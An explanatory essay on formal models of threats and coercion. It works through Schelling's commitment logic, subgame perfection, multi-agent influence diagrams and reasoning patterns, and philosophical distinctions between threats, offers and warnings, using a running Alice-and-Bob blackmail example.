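# Threats and coercion between agents: formal models and bargaining under coercion

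## The basic threat game

In game theory, a threat is a declared or committed rule under which one agent, the threatener, will harm another, the target, if the target refuses a demand. The harm itself does not benefit the threatener. Blackmailers make threats in this sense, and so does a union that threatens a strike or a state that threatens a war, if carrying out the threat would leave it worse off. A successful threat coerces the target, changing what it does by attaching harm to the option it would otherwise have chosen.

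Suppose Alice tells Bob to pay her or she will damage his property, and that doing the damage would cost her money. Once Bob has refused, the damage can no longer win her the payment, so she would do better to drop the matter. If Bob can see that, he has no reason to pay. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) argues that Alice has no incentive to carry out the threat, either before Bob refuses or after, but may well have an incentive to bind herself to carrying it out, because "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end".

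### Alice and Bob

Alice can do $100 of damage to Bob at a cost of $10 to herself. She can leave him alone, or she can demand $40 and threaten to do the damage if he does not pay. If she makes the demand, Bob either pays or refuses. If he refuses, Alice decides whether to carry out the threat.

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. Here the payoffs are dollars gained or lost compared with Alice leaving Bob alone. Alice's payoff is listed first. The tree below shows every way the game can go.

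```
Alice
 ├─ leaves Bob alone ........................ (0, 0)
 └─ demands $40
     Bob
      ├─ complies ........................... (40, -40)
      └─ refuses
          Alice
           ├─ harms Bob ..................... (-10, -100)
           └─ does nothing .................. (0, 0)
```

If Bob complies, $40 passes from him to Alice and their combined total is unchanged, but if Alice harms him, they lose $110 between them. The payoffs must include everything a player cares about, including spite. If Alice got $15 worth of pleasure from hurting Bob for refusing, her payoff from harming him would be 5 instead of -10, so she would want to carry out the threat and its credibility would need no further explanation.

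A strategy specifies what a player would do at every point where that player might have to choose. Bob chooses at one point and has two strategies, while Alice chooses at two points and has four. Each of Alice's strategies includes a decision about what to do if Bob refuses, even if she is certain that he will pay. This requirement is essential to the theory of threats because Bob's decision depends on what Alice would do after a refusal, even if he never refuses.

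Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, represented the part of the game that follows the demand as a two-by-two table. The victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can punish or accept. With Alice's and Bob's payoffs filled in, the table looks like this:

| | Bob complies | Bob resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice would punish resistance** | (40, -40) | (-10, -100) |
| **Alice would accept resistance** | (40, -40) | (0, 0) |

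The two entries under "complies" are identical because Alice's rows are plans for what to do if Bob resists, and she uses neither plan if he complies.

### The game without commitment

Suppose first that nothing binds Alice to her word. The natural way to solve the tree is backward induction, which means starting at the last choice, working out what the player there would do, and using the answer to settle the choice before it. The last choice is Alice's. Harming Bob gives her -10 and doing nothing gives her 0, so she does nothing. Bob can follow this reasoning, so he compares -40 from complying with 0 from refusing, and he refuses. Alice therefore gets 0 whether or not she makes the demand. If making it reduced her payoff even slightly, she would not make it.

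Nash equilibrium, game theory's best-known solution concept, gives a less definite answer. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. According to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), John Nash arrived at Princeton in September 1948 and by November 1949 had the definition ready for publication, along with a proof that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomize.

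Ellsberg's table has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In the first, Bob resists and Alice does not punish him, so she gets nothing. Bob would lose $40 by complying instead, and Alice would lose $10 by punishing. In the second, Bob complies because Alice would punish resistance, and she collects $40. Neither can gain by switching, because resisting would increase Bob's loss from $40 to $100, and Alice gets the same $40 whether or not she plans to punish.

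The equilibrium in which Bob pays $40 is flawed because it depends on a threat that Alice would not carry out. Her plan to punish him costs her nothing only because he never refuses. If he did, she would have to choose between punishing him, which gives her -10, and doing nothing, which gives her 0, so she would abandon the plan.

The German economist Reinhard Selten supplied the standard remedy, subgame perfection, in 1965, according to Econlib's biography of him. The concept applies to the game tree rather than the payoff table. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single decision and includes everything that could follow. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, including those the players never reach. The smallest subgame here is Alice's final choice, where punishing is a mistake. "Comply, because she would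 punish" is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not subgame perfect, while "Refuse, because she would do nothing" is both. When a game is finite and every player sees all earlier moves, as here, backward induction finds exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria.

John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with Nash and Selten, explained at the seminar recorded by Kuhn and colleagues that a set of strategies can satisfy Nash's definition of equilibrium even if some of them are irrational. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* uses the term "empty threats" for what Selten excluded.

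### The game with commitment

Now suppose Alice has one more move. Before she makes her demand, she can bind herself to harm Bob if he refuses, in a way that she cannot undo and that Bob can see. This move is a commitment, a step that binds an agent in advance to an action it might later prefer not to take. It removes the branch of the game tree on which Bob refuses and Alice does nothing.

Backward induction on the altered tree gives the opposite result. If Bob refuses, the harm now follows without any further choice by Alice, so he compares -40 with -100 and complies. Alice anticipates this and binds herself, since she gets 40 if she does and 0 if she does not. The outcome in which Bob pays is now subgame perfect, which it was not in the original game. Alice gains $40 by giving up an option, and she never spends the $10 because Bob never refuses. Schelling described the general relation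 as a paradox: the more certain it is that threateners would carry out a threat, the less likely it is that they will have to.

Bob has to know about the commitment before he decides. Schelling compared the situation to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", under which responsibility for an accident depends on who last had the power to prevent it. A commitment in bargaining leaves that last chance with the other party, who knows he has it. If Alice bound herself in secret, Bob would reason as he did in the original game and refuse, and she would then pay $10 to do $100 of damage and gain nothing.

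Alice's threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt her more than Bob. Schelling made this point against the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who had used that comparison to judge whether a threat was plausible. He compared two payoff tables in which the players rank the outcomes in the same order, but carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener far more in one than in the other. Both tables have the same solution. Similarly, if the cost to Alice of doing the damage rose from $10 to $500, five times what Bob would suffer, Bob would still face a choice between losing $40 and losing $100, so he would still pay. For the same reason, nothing in this game fixes the demand at $40, and a perfectly committed Alice could ask for $99.

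That result requires perfect commitment and a Bob who makes no mistakes, as Schelling conceded. If Bob might misunderstand the threat or act irrationally, Alice has to consider how much she would lose if it failed. If she would lose $10, she gains on average from committing herself as long as the chance that Bob refuses is below 80 percent. If she would lose $500, the chance has to be below about 7 percent. Luce and Raiffa's initial intuition is therefore partly right, but because of the risk to Alice rather than how her pain compares with Bob's.

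Commitments in practice are also rarely absolute. Alice's last choice changes in the same way if she can still do nothing but doing so would cost her more than $10, for example through a forfeit. If Bob doubts that this commitment will hold, his decision depends on the critical risk, which is the probability of punishment above which he does better by complying than by refusing.

### Deterrence and compellence

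Deterrence uses a threat to keep the target from doing something, so the threatener can set up the punishment and wait while the target decides whether and when to test the threat. Schelling proposed the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment* for using a threat to make the target do something. This requires the threatener to set a deadline and usually to act first.

Alice's demand for money is compellent, but the same numbers can describe deterrence. Suppose Bob is about to take over a customer worth $40 a year to whichever of them has the account, and Alice threatens to do the same $100 of damage to him if he does. We measure payoffs relative to the outcome in which he takes the customer and she does nothing. If he holds off, she is $40 better off and he is $40 worse off. If he goes ahead and she punishes him, the payoffs are again (-10, -100). The game tree after the threat is also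 the same. The two cases differ in who has to act and by when, which a payoff table doesn't show.

Compelling someone to act can be harder than deterring them. Schelling's illustration is a car parked across a road. Its driver can sit still and leave the decision to collide to whoever comes along. A driver who wants the parked car moved must get up so much speed that he can no longer stop, and do it early enough for the other to get out of the way. The terms of a deterrent threat also tend to be clearer, since "go back" leaves open how far, while "stay where you are" does not.

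Both kinds of threat depend on an assurance that compliance will avert the harm. Schelling observed that "one more step and I shoot" deters nobody unless it implies that the gunman won't shoot if the other man stops. If Alice had committed to doing the damage whatever Bob did, he would lose $140 by paying and only $100 by refusing, so he would refuse.

In the running example, Bob can believe that Alice won't harm him once he has paid, because doing so would cost her $10 and bring her nothing. That same cost undermines her original threat. The payoffs don't assure Bob that she won't make a second demand. The game tree ends when he pays, but in practice Alice could come back the next week for another $40. Schelling thought this assurance was the harder one to give in advance without a long record of keeping one's word, and remarked that ordinary blackmailers have trouble with it too.

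### Where the model came from

The two solutions of Alice's game correspond to a distinction that Nash introduced in the early 1950s between cooperative and non-cooperative games. As Harsanyi explained in the seminar of Kuhn and colleagues, players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats in a cooperative game but can do neither in a non-cooperative one. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended Nash's earlier bargaining theory to cases involving threats, chiefly by letting threats change the disagreement point, which is the set of payoffs the parties receive if bargaining fails. Nash also proposed analysing cooperative games by turning each step of the negotiation into a move in a larger non-cooperative game. Adding a move to the game tree in which Alice binds herself applies that proposal on a very small scale.

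The subject became urgent during the cold war. Kuhn and colleagues note that American military agencies paid for most of the early research, and that its applications shifted from problems such as missile defence towards deterrence. Schelling nonetheless complained in 1960 that the scientific literature on deterrence could not compare with the literature on inflation, Asiatic flu or smog. He contributed by treating commitment as a move that players make and asking what makes it possible.

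Ellsberg gave his lecture on blackmail on 10 March 1959, but the RAND Corporation did not print it until 1968. He used "coercion" for both blackmail and deterrence. He also identified the difficulty that Selten's concept later made precise, which is that a threat is somewhat implausible because carrying it out would hurt the threatener. Ellsberg thought the threatener's problem was to make the threat plausible enough. Because that depends on how the victim judges the payoffs and the risks, he concluded that successful blackmail is an art beyond the scope of logic.

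## How a threatener's decision reaches its own payoff through the target

Alice loses $10 if she harms Bob after he has refused, but gains $40 if she commits in advance to the same harm and he gives in. Backward induction on the two game trees yields both results, but a tree lists sequences of moves without directly showing which things depend on which. A graph of the dependencies shows the routes by which Alice's decision affects her own payoff. Carrying out the harm costs her $10 whatever Bob thinks about it, while she can gain the $40 only through Bob's decision.

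### Influence diagrams with several agents

An influence diagram is a graph of decisions, chance events and payoffs. Its arrows show what affects what and who observes what. Influence diagrams were originally for analysing the choices of a single decision-maker. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended them to games.

The graph has three kinds of node, and its arrows never form a loop. A chance node stands for something that no agent chooses, such as the weather, and has probabilities that may depend on other nodes. A decision node belongs to one agent, which chooses its value. A payoff node, usually called a utility node, also belongs to one agent and turns the values of the nodes that point to it into a number. If an agent has several payoff nodes, its total payoff is the sum of their numbers.

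An arrow into a chance node or a payoff node represents an effect on that node. An arrow into a decision node represents information, meaning that the agent knows the value at the arrow's tail when it decides. If no arrow runs from an event to a decision, the agent decides without having observed that event.

*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) compares an influence diagram with a game tree, using the example of a company that lets an algorithm decide whether to hire a worker. The algorithm observes whether the worker went to university, but not the worker's temperament, which is either hard-working or lazy. The game tree shows the hiring decision at four separate points, with dotted lines between the points that the algorithm cannot tell apart. The influence diagram shows the decision once, and the missing arrow from temperament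 to hiring indicates that the algorithm doesn't observe temperament.

Koller and Milch also gave a test, based on the graph alone, for whether one decision is strategically relevant to another, meaning that an agent must consider the first to make the second well. In the game without commitment, Bob has to consider what Alice would do if he refused. Alice already knows his answer when she decides whether to harm him, so she doesn't need to consider how he reached it. The right order is therefore to solve her decision first and then his, which is backward induction with the order determined from the graph. In larger games, the same test can split one hard problem into several easier ones.

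### Four reasons to care about a choice

In *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, Pfeffer and Gal (2007) asked what must hold in such a graph for an agent to care which option it picks. They identified four reasoning patterns and tied each to an arrangement of paths. Antos and Pfeffer (2008) later turned these patterns into an algorithm in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*.

An agent's decision has a direct effect if it can change the agent's own payoff along a path that doesn't go through another agent's decision. The path can include any number of chance events. For example, if Alice lights a fuse, it may or may not burn down, and the explosion may or may not injure her. The effect is still direct because nobody else makes a decision along the way.

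In the manipulation pattern, an agent affects another agent's payoff so that the other's decision changes in a way that benefits the first. In signalling, an agent knows something that matters to another agent's payoff and acts to convey it, expecting a response that benefits itself. In the remaining pattern, revealing or denying, an agent controls whether another agent learns something. Alice would be using this pattern if she chose whether to let Bob inspect the machine that would do the damage.

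Threats mostly work through manipulation. For Alice's decision to manipulate Bob's, the graph must contain three paths, each following the arrows in their own direction:

1. a path from Alice's decision to Bob's decision that passes through no other decision;
2. a path from Bob's decision to Alice's payoff;
3. a path from Alice's decision to Bob's payoff that does not pass through Bob's decision.

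Bob can respond to what Alice does only if the first path exists. Without the second, Alice would not care how he responded. Without the third, she could not influence his choice, because nothing she did could change what his options were worth to him. Antos and Pfeffer add that any further decision along the second or third path must itself be part of one of the four patterns, because otherwise the path would depend on an agent with no reason to prefer one option to another.

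Pfeffer and Gal proved that these four patterns are enough: every motivated decision takes part in at least one of them, provided all agents play "well-distinguishing" strategies. A decision is motivated if, for at least one combination of things the agent might observe, two of the agent's options give it different expected payoffs. A strategy is well-distinguishing if the agent never varies its choice according to information that makes no difference to that choice. This restriction never leaves a game without a solution, because there is always at least one Nash equilibrium in which every agent's strategy is well-distinguishing.

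The theorem lets an analyst rule out any decision that takes part in no pattern, because the agent has nothing to gain from making it carefully. Pfeffer and Gal's converse is weaker. If a pattern holds, some probabilities and payoffs on that graph would make the agent care about the decision, but the actual ones may not.

### Alice decides after Bob refuses

None of these papers analyses the game between Alice and Bob, so what follows applies their definitions to it. Alice has already made her demand, and the payoffs are the same as before.

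Without commitment, the diagram has two decisions. Bob pays or refuses, and Alice sees his choice before she either harms him or does nothing. An arrow from his decision to hers represents this information, and both decisions have arrows to both payoffs. Unlike the game tree, the diagram also lets Alice harm Bob after he has paid, because her decision node exists whatever he does. Hammond and colleagues concede that trees are sometimes better for games in which a player moves only on some branches. The difference does not matter here, because harming Bob after he has paid would also cost Alice $10 and gain her nothing.

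Alice's decision about the harm has a direct effect, because an arrow runs from it to her payoff. Manipulation, signalling, and revealing or denying all require a path from her decision to Bob's. There is none, because the only arrow between the two decisions runs from his to hers. Carrying out the harm would therefore only cost her $10, so she does nothing.

Bob's decision meets all three conditions for manipulating Alice. She sees what he does, her choice affects his payoff, and his payment affects hers. Given this graph, Bob could therefore have a reason to pay in order to change what Alice does next. With the present numbers he has none, because harming him costs her $10 whether he pays or not. Suppose instead that Alice got $15 worth of pleasure from hurting Bob after a refusal, which would leave the graph's arrows unchanged. She would then harm him if he refused and leave him alone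 if he paid, so he would pay $40 to avoid losing $100.

### Bob sees a binding commitment

Now suppose Alice can bind herself before Bob decides, and Bob can see whether she has. The harm changes from a decision node to a chance node whose outcome is fixed by the values of the other nodes. It happens if, and only if, Alice has bound herself and Bob refuses. The diagram has the following arrows.

```
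Alice binds herself or not ───> Bob pays or refuses  (he sees it)
Alice binds herself or not ───> harm
Bob pays or refuses ──────────> harm
Bob pays or refuses ──────────> Alice's payoff       (+40 if he pays)
Bob pays or refuses ──────────> Bob's payoff         (-40 if he pays)
harm ─────────────────────────> Alice's payoff       (-10)
harm ─────────────────────────> Bob's payoff         (-100)
```

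Alice's decision to bind herself affects Bob's decision through the top arrow. His decision affects her payoff when he pays. Her decision also affects his payoff through the harm, along a path that does not include his decision. These three effects meet the conditions for manipulation.

Her commitment also affects her own payoff directly, through the harm. This path counts as direct even though it runs through a chance node. On its own, the direct effect gives her a reason not to commit, because it can only lose her $10 or change nothing. Her only reason to commit is therefore the effect on Bob's choice.

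A threat can fail if an arrow is missing from the diagram. If Alice binds herself in secret, the top arrow disappears because her decision no longer reaches Bob's. If Bob is fully insured against the damage, the arrow from the harm to his payoff disappears, and she has nothing to threaten him with. In both cases, only the direct effect of her decision on her own payoff is left, and she does better not to bind herself. If the $40 went to a stranger whose gains don't matter to her, Alice would have no reason to make the threat, but the pattern would remain because Bob's decision would still reach her payoff through the harm.

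The three conditions omit an arrow that seems essential to a threat, the one from the target's decision to the harm. Suppose Alice bound herself to harm Bob whether he paid or not. Her commitment would still reach his decision, his decision would still reach her payoff, and the harm would still reach his payoff, so the graph would still meet the conditions for manipulation. Yet Bob would refuse, because paying would no longer spare him the harm. The conditions require that Alice can affect Bob's payoff, but not that she affects the difference in payoff between his options, which determines his choice.

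### Alice only speaks

Suppose instead that Alice has no way to bind herself. She can announce that she will harm Bob if he refuses, but she still decides afterwards whether to do it. The diagram now has a third decision, the announcement. Arrows run from it to Bob's decision, because he hears it, and to Alice's later decision, because she remembers it, but not to either payoff, because the announcement does not directly affect them.

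Alice's announcement looks at first like manipulation because it can affect Bob's decision, which affects her payoff, and it can also affect his payoff through her later choice about the harm. This last path exists only because the graph allows for the possibility that her announcement influences that choice.

Antos and Pfeffer's algorithm rules out that possibility by repeating two steps. The identification step tests every decision for the four patterns. If a decision has none of them, the algorithm replaces it with a random event in which every option is equally likely, and cuts the arrows leading into it. The pruning step, which Antos and Pfeffer took from Milch and Koller's work on ignorable information, removes a remaining information arrow if the agent could learn nothing more about its payoff from that information, given its choice and everything else it observes. The algorithm stops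 when neither step changes anything.

The identification step finds a pattern for each of the three decisions and leaves the graph unchanged. The pruning step then removes two arrows. When Alice decides whether to punish Bob, she already knows whether he has paid. Her payoff depends only on that and on what she does now, so her earlier announcement is irrelevant, and the step removes the arrow from the announcement to the punishment. The announcement mattered to Bob only because it might have affected what Alice would do. Since it no longer can, it gives him no information about his own payoff, and the step removes the arrow from the announcement to Bob's decision too. (The published procedure tests the arrows together instead of in this order, but reaches the same result.) With no arrows leaving it, the announcement has no pattern in the next round, and the algorithm turns it into a coin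 toss that nobody observes. The result is the diagram of the game without commitment.

Antos and Pfeffer's example works in much the same way. Player A receives a card marked high, medium or low and tells player B what it is, truthfully or not. B wins $10 by guessing correctly. A receives $10 if B guesses high, $5 for medium and $2 for low, whatever the card is. Player C, who has also seen the card, tries to predict B's guess, and B sees the prediction before guessing. Because the card doesn't affect A's payoff, A has no reason to tell the truth, and B has no reason to listen. The same goes for C. The algorithm removes all this communication, which reduces a game tree with 27 endings to two separate trees with nine each. With *n* players like C, a tree with 3^(*n*+2) endings becomes *n*+1 trees with nine each. The running time grows at worst in proportion to *D*²*N*²*E*, where *D* is the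 number of decisions, *N* the number of nodes and *E* the number of arrows, which is fast compared with the known methods for computing equilibria.

The restriction to well-distinguishing strategies rules out another Nash equilibrium of the game with the announcement, in which Alice plans to punish a refusal only if she has announced the threat, and Bob pays if he hears it. Her announcement matters there only because she plans to base her decision to punish on it, even though it doesn't affect her payoff from punishing. A well-distinguishing strategy can't do that. Antos and Pfeffer thought the assumption reasonable for computational agents but left open whether people ignore signals that don't affect their payoffs.

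Some people would feel bound by what they had announced. If going back on her word made Alice worse off, an arrow would run from the announcement to her payoff, and the pruning argument would fail. The announcement would then be a form of commitment, because it would bear on her later choice and hence on Bob's payoff.

Pruning also doesn't eliminate empty threats by itself. The remaining game still has the flawed Nash equilibrium in which Bob pays because Alice would supposedly punish any refusal, whether or not she had announced a threat. Excluding this equilibrium requires subgame perfection, which Hammond and colleagues extended to influence diagrams in 2021. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) reports that a diagram often contains more subgames than the matching tree, so subgame perfection rules out more non-credible threats in the diagram.

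### When Bob is unsure about Alice

The announcement was irrelevant in the game where Bob knew exactly what Alice wanted. Suppose instead that he doesn't know whether she is ordinary and would lose $10 by harming him, or spiteful and would gain a net $5 by punishing a refusal. The diagram then gains a chance node for her temperament, which only Alice observes. Her temperament affects her payoff and therefore what she will do if Bob refuses.

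Alice's announcement still doesn't bind her later conduct, and pruning still removes the arrow from the announcement to the punishment. This time the arrow to Bob remains, because a spiteful Alice might speak differently from an ordinary one, and her temperament determines whether a refusal would cost Bob $100. Her announcement could therefore give him information about his own payoff. This is signalling, because Alice knows something Bob would like to know, he hears what she says, and his response affects her. In *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, Antos and Pfeffer proposed extending the patterns to games like this, in which players have private information.

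Bob does better to pay if he thinks the chance that Alice is spiteful is above 40 percent. Both types of Alice want him to think so, because an ordinary Alice gets $40 if he pays and nothing if he refuses, while a spiteful Alice gets $40 instead of $5. If threatening is free, both will threaten, and Bob will learn nothing from the threat. Antos and Pfeffer acknowledged that their method has this limitation. The graph can meet the conditions for signalling even when the sender would choose the same action whatever she knew, in which case the receiver should ignore her.

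The threat becomes informative if making it distresses an ordinary Alice more than a spiteful one, say by the equivalent of $45 rather than $5. An ordinary Alice would then lose by threatening even if Bob paid. A spiteful Alice would gain $35 if he paid, which is more than the $5 she would get if he refused and she punished him. Bob can therefore infer from the threat that Alice is spiteful, so he pays.

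University plays this role in the version of the hiring game that Hammond and colleagues published in 2023. A job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, and studying subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. If half of all workers are hard-working, there is an equilibrium in which lazy workers never study, hard-working workers study half the time, and the company hires every graduate and four fifths of non-graduates. A degree then proves that its holder is hard-working, even though studying doesn't make anyone hard-working.

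Bob might also know what Alice wants but be unsure how she makes decisions. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) develops a formalism of that name for this kind of doubt. It represents each possible account of another agent's reasoning as a separate diagram and assigns probabilities to the diagrams. In one example, two baseball managers have both received expert advice, and each believes that the other will follow it with probability 0.7 and will otherwise work out the best response. Bob could similarly use one diagram in which Alice does whatever she said she would do and another in which she weighs the $10 when the time comes. If he gives the first more than a 40 percent chance, he pays, so Alice can profit from his uncertainty even if she has no intention of following through.

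### What the graph leaves out

The four patterns identify routes by which a decision might matter, but not how much it matters. Antos and Pfeffer state that their algorithm cannot calculate how much a player would gain from an action under a given pattern. If the damage would cost Bob $30 instead of $100, he would rather suffer it than pay $40, and Alice's threat would fail, but the diagram would be unchanged. The threat would also fail, with the same diagram, if Alice raised her demand from $40 to $140, since Bob would refuse a demand larger than the harm.

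Giving advice based on the patterns therefore requires numerical values. *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2009) uses the patterns to derive a separate evaluation function for each decision in a game. In a repeated game between a principal, who offers payment, and an agent, who does the work, participants who received the resulting advice did better than those who received none. This result supports using the patterns to help people choose well, but it doesn't show that people reason in those terms unprompted.

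A threat and an offer of reward also have the same graph. Suppose Bob owns something worth $40 to him and $100 to Alice, and she binds herself to pay him $60 if he hands it over. He sees her commitment, his decision affects her payoff, and her payment affects his payoff. Changing "harm" to "payment" in the diagram of the commitment leaves every arrow in place. The trade leaves Alice $40 better off and Bob $20 better off than if they had never met, whereas giving in to her threat left Bob $40 worse off.

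"Manipulation" is a technical term in this literature and doesn't imply wrongdoing. Antos and Pfeffer apply it to an employer who offers a higher price so that a worker will find it worthwhile to make an effort. In their two-stage version of the game, the worker also manipulates the employer by making an effort at first to earn a better offer, and can then exploit the employer's trust in the second stage. Separating coercion from ordinary trade requires comparing each proposal with a baseline, which the diagram doesn't contain.

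### What changes when someone intervenes

A plain influence diagram lets an observer predict what will follow a threat they have seen, but it generally doesn't let a policymaker predict what would happen if someone were made to issue one. Agents who issue threats are often unlike those who don't, so the two outcomes can differ.

*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) gives a worked example of deterrence. A state is militarily strong or weak with equal probability, and it issues either an explicit warning or a vague one. Its adversary then decides whether to attack. The state gets 1 if it is not attacked. If it is attacked, it gets 0 if it is strong and -1 if it is weak. The adversary loses 1,000 by attacking a strong state and gains 1 by attacking a weak one. In one equilibrium, the state issues an explicit warning only when it is strong, and the adversary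 attacks only when the state is weak, whatever the warning said.

An observer who sees an explicit warning in this equilibrium can expect the state to receive 1, because only strong states issue explicit warnings and nobody attacks a strong state. If the state's allies force it to issue one regardless of its strength, half the time it is strong and gets 1, and half the time it is weak, is attacked and gets -1. Its expected payoff is then 0, the same as without interference, so the warning is correlated with safety but does not cause it. Antos and Pfeffer's pruning step supports the same conclusion. An adversary that can observe the state's strength directly learns nothing more from the wording, so the step removes the arrow from the warning to the attack.

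Calculations of this kind need arrows that represent causes and not just statistical dependence. Hammond and colleagues (2023) define a causal game as a multi-agent influence diagram in which the arrows are causal whichever strategies the agents adopt. They distinguish two kinds of intervention. After a post-policy intervention, the agents keep the strategies they have already chosen. Agents learn of a pre-policy intervention before they choose, so they can adapt to it. To represent the difference, the paper gives every node an extra parent that stands for the rule or probabilities governing it. Arrows between these extra nodes show what each agent takes into account when it picks its strategy. A pre-policy intervention changes one of the extra nodes, while a post-policy intervention changes an ordinary one.

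In the hiring game, the worker's payoff can depend heavily on whether the company knows how the choice to study was made. If somebody forces the worker to go to university without the company's knowledge, the company still treats a degree as it did before. The worker's expected payoff is then 3.5 if the company hires graduates, but it can be as low as -1.5 in an equilibrium where nobody studies and the company would reject graduates. If a public lottery decides who goes, the company knows that a degree is no longer evidence of temperament, so it does best to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff rises to 4.25.

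Timing matters in the same way for Alice's threat, because preventing the damage helps Bob only if it changes what he expects to happen when he refuses. Suppose that, in the equilibrium where Alice binds herself and Bob pays, a guard makes the damage impossible but neither of them finds out. Bob still loses $40, since no damage was going to occur anyway. If they learn about the guard before choosing their strategies, Bob refuses and Alice has no reason to bind herself, so neither gains or loses anything.

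The same refusal by Bob can similarly help or hurt him, depending on whether it influences Alice's choice of strategy. If Alice learns before committing herself that Bob will refuse whatever she does, she leaves him alone, because binding herself could only cost her $10. Bob is then $40 better off than if he had paid. If something stops his payment after Alice has bound herself, the harm follows. Alice loses $10 and Bob loses $100, which leaves him $60 worse off than if he had paid.

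## What separates a threat from an offer, a warning and a trade

Alice's threat has the same influence diagram as an offer to buy something from Bob, and adding numbers to the diagram does not always distinguish them. Suppose a flood is about to do $100 of damage to Bob's property. Alice is driving leftover sandbags to the dump, which will charge her $10 to take them. She offers them to Bob for $40 and has committed to dumping them if he refuses. The table compares this offer with her committed threat to do the damage herself.

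| | Bob pays | Bob refuses | Alice never approaches Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens to do the damage** | (40, -40) | (-10, -100) | (0, 0) |
| **Alice offers the sandbags** | (40, -40) | (-10, -100) | (-10, -100) |

The two proposals differ only in the last column, which gives the baseline, the outcome used to judge whether a proposal makes the target better or worse off. Paying the threatener leaves Bob $40 worse off than if she had stayed away, while buying the sandbags leaves him $60 better off.

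Even here someone could dispute the baseline. Alice would have saved $10 by giving Bob the sandbags, and perhaps she should have. Her price of $40 leaves him worse off than a free gift would.

### Threats, promises and warnings

Schelling distinguished threats from warnings by what the speaker will want to do when the time comes. Someone making a threat commits to doing something they would then rather not do, while someone giving a warning reports what they will want to do anyway. A promise is like a threat in that the speaker may later not want to carry it out, but the speaker has to act when a promise works, rather than when it fails. In this usage, an ordinary Alice who would lose $10 by harming Bob is threatening him. If she is spiteful and would come out $5 ahead by punishing a refusal, she is only warning him, even if she uses the same words.

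Most people classify threats differently. The psychologists López-Rousseau and Ketelaar tested a rule for classifying statements of the form "if you do this, that will happen". If the speaker would bring about the consequence, the statement is a threat when the consequence is bad for the listener and a reward when it is good. Otherwise, a bad consequence makes it a warning and a good one makes it a tip. The rule predicted 92 percent of people's classifications, according to Amgoud, Bonnefon and Prade, in *The logical handling of threats, rewards, tips, and warnings*. It classifies both versions of Alice as making threats, because either would do the damage herself.

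Amgoud and colleagues turned the rule into formal definitions and added a condition that the act a threat is meant to prevent must be bad for the speaker. They score consequences on a scale with a neutral zero, and they assume that if doing something is good for an agent, not doing it is bad for that agent. Under these definitions, "If you pay, I'll give you the sandbags" is a reward and "if you don't pay, I won't give you the sandbags" is a threat, although both sentences describe the same deal. The assumption treats withholding a benefit as equivalent to doing harm, but whether it is equivalent is what a baseline has to settle.

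Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, distinguishes threats by what the speaker is trying to change. Biggs is standing over the last slice of pizza, which is worth 5 to him and 3 to Wedge, who is across the room. If Wedge says she will punch Biggs for taking it, she is trying to make him accept that he is now in a different game, in which taking the slice gives him -10. A threat is a move intended to cause this shift. If Luke, a bystander, tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him, Luke gives the same information but is only warning Biggs, because Luke has no power over what happens next.

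The baseline in this account is the game both players accept, including facts they ought to know even if they don't. If everyone at a party knows that whoever takes the last slice gets punched, reminding someone of this is not a threat. Likewise, a chess player who points out that a move would expose the opponent's king is not making a threat, because they are describing the game they are both already playing.

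Schiller admits that the line between a warning and a threat blurs when speakers predict their own conduct. Someone who shouts that a rope bridge will break if a friend steps onto it is giving a warning. In a sinister version, the speaker believes that he will push the friend off if she tries to cross, and tells her so. He also seems to be reporting a fact about the world, but he still has to decide whether to push her. Schiller treats that decision as relevant but does not claim that it settles every case.

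Schiller also counts what a sadist says as a threat, and a credible one, whereas Schelling would call it a warning. They disagree partly over the word "threat", because Schelling's distinction depends on whether the speaker needs a commitment to be believed, and Schiller's on whether the speaker changed the choice the listener thought he had.

### Nozick's conditions and his two baselines

Philosophers had mostly tied coercion to force and threats of force until 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. That year the American philosopher Robert Nozick published an essay, also called "Coercion", that changed the subject. He started from conditions proposed by the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, as the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) explains. In outline, Alice coerces Bob into paying when:

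1. she threatens to bring about some consequence if he does not pay;
2. that consequence makes not paying substantially worse for him;
3. she makes the threat in order to get him to pay, and means him to realise it;
4. he pays;
5. he does so at least partly to avoid the consequence.

Under the last two conditions, a threat counts as coercion only if it succeeds. In an example from Kiener's *Coercion*, a robber does not coerce a victim who thinks the gun is a fake but hands over the money out of pity. A bluff can still coerce, even if the bluffer could never have carried out the threat. Some later writers dropped the requirement of success because they wanted a name for what the robber does, not for its effect.

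The first condition relies on the idea of a threat, which Nozick explained as a proposal to make someone worse off than they would be in the normal or expected course of events. He distinguished two versions of that course, the predicted baseline (what would normally happen) and the moral baseline (what morality requires). The two coincide in "your money or your life", since people neither expect nor deserve to be shot for keeping their money.

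Nozick distinguished the normal baseline from the moral one with the example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what the owner ought to do, because he should not be beating anyone. According to Kiener, Nozick resolved such conflicts by using whichever baseline the target prefers, which makes the proposal a threat because the slave would rather not be beaten. Critics objected that this makes the classification depend on the target's tastes.

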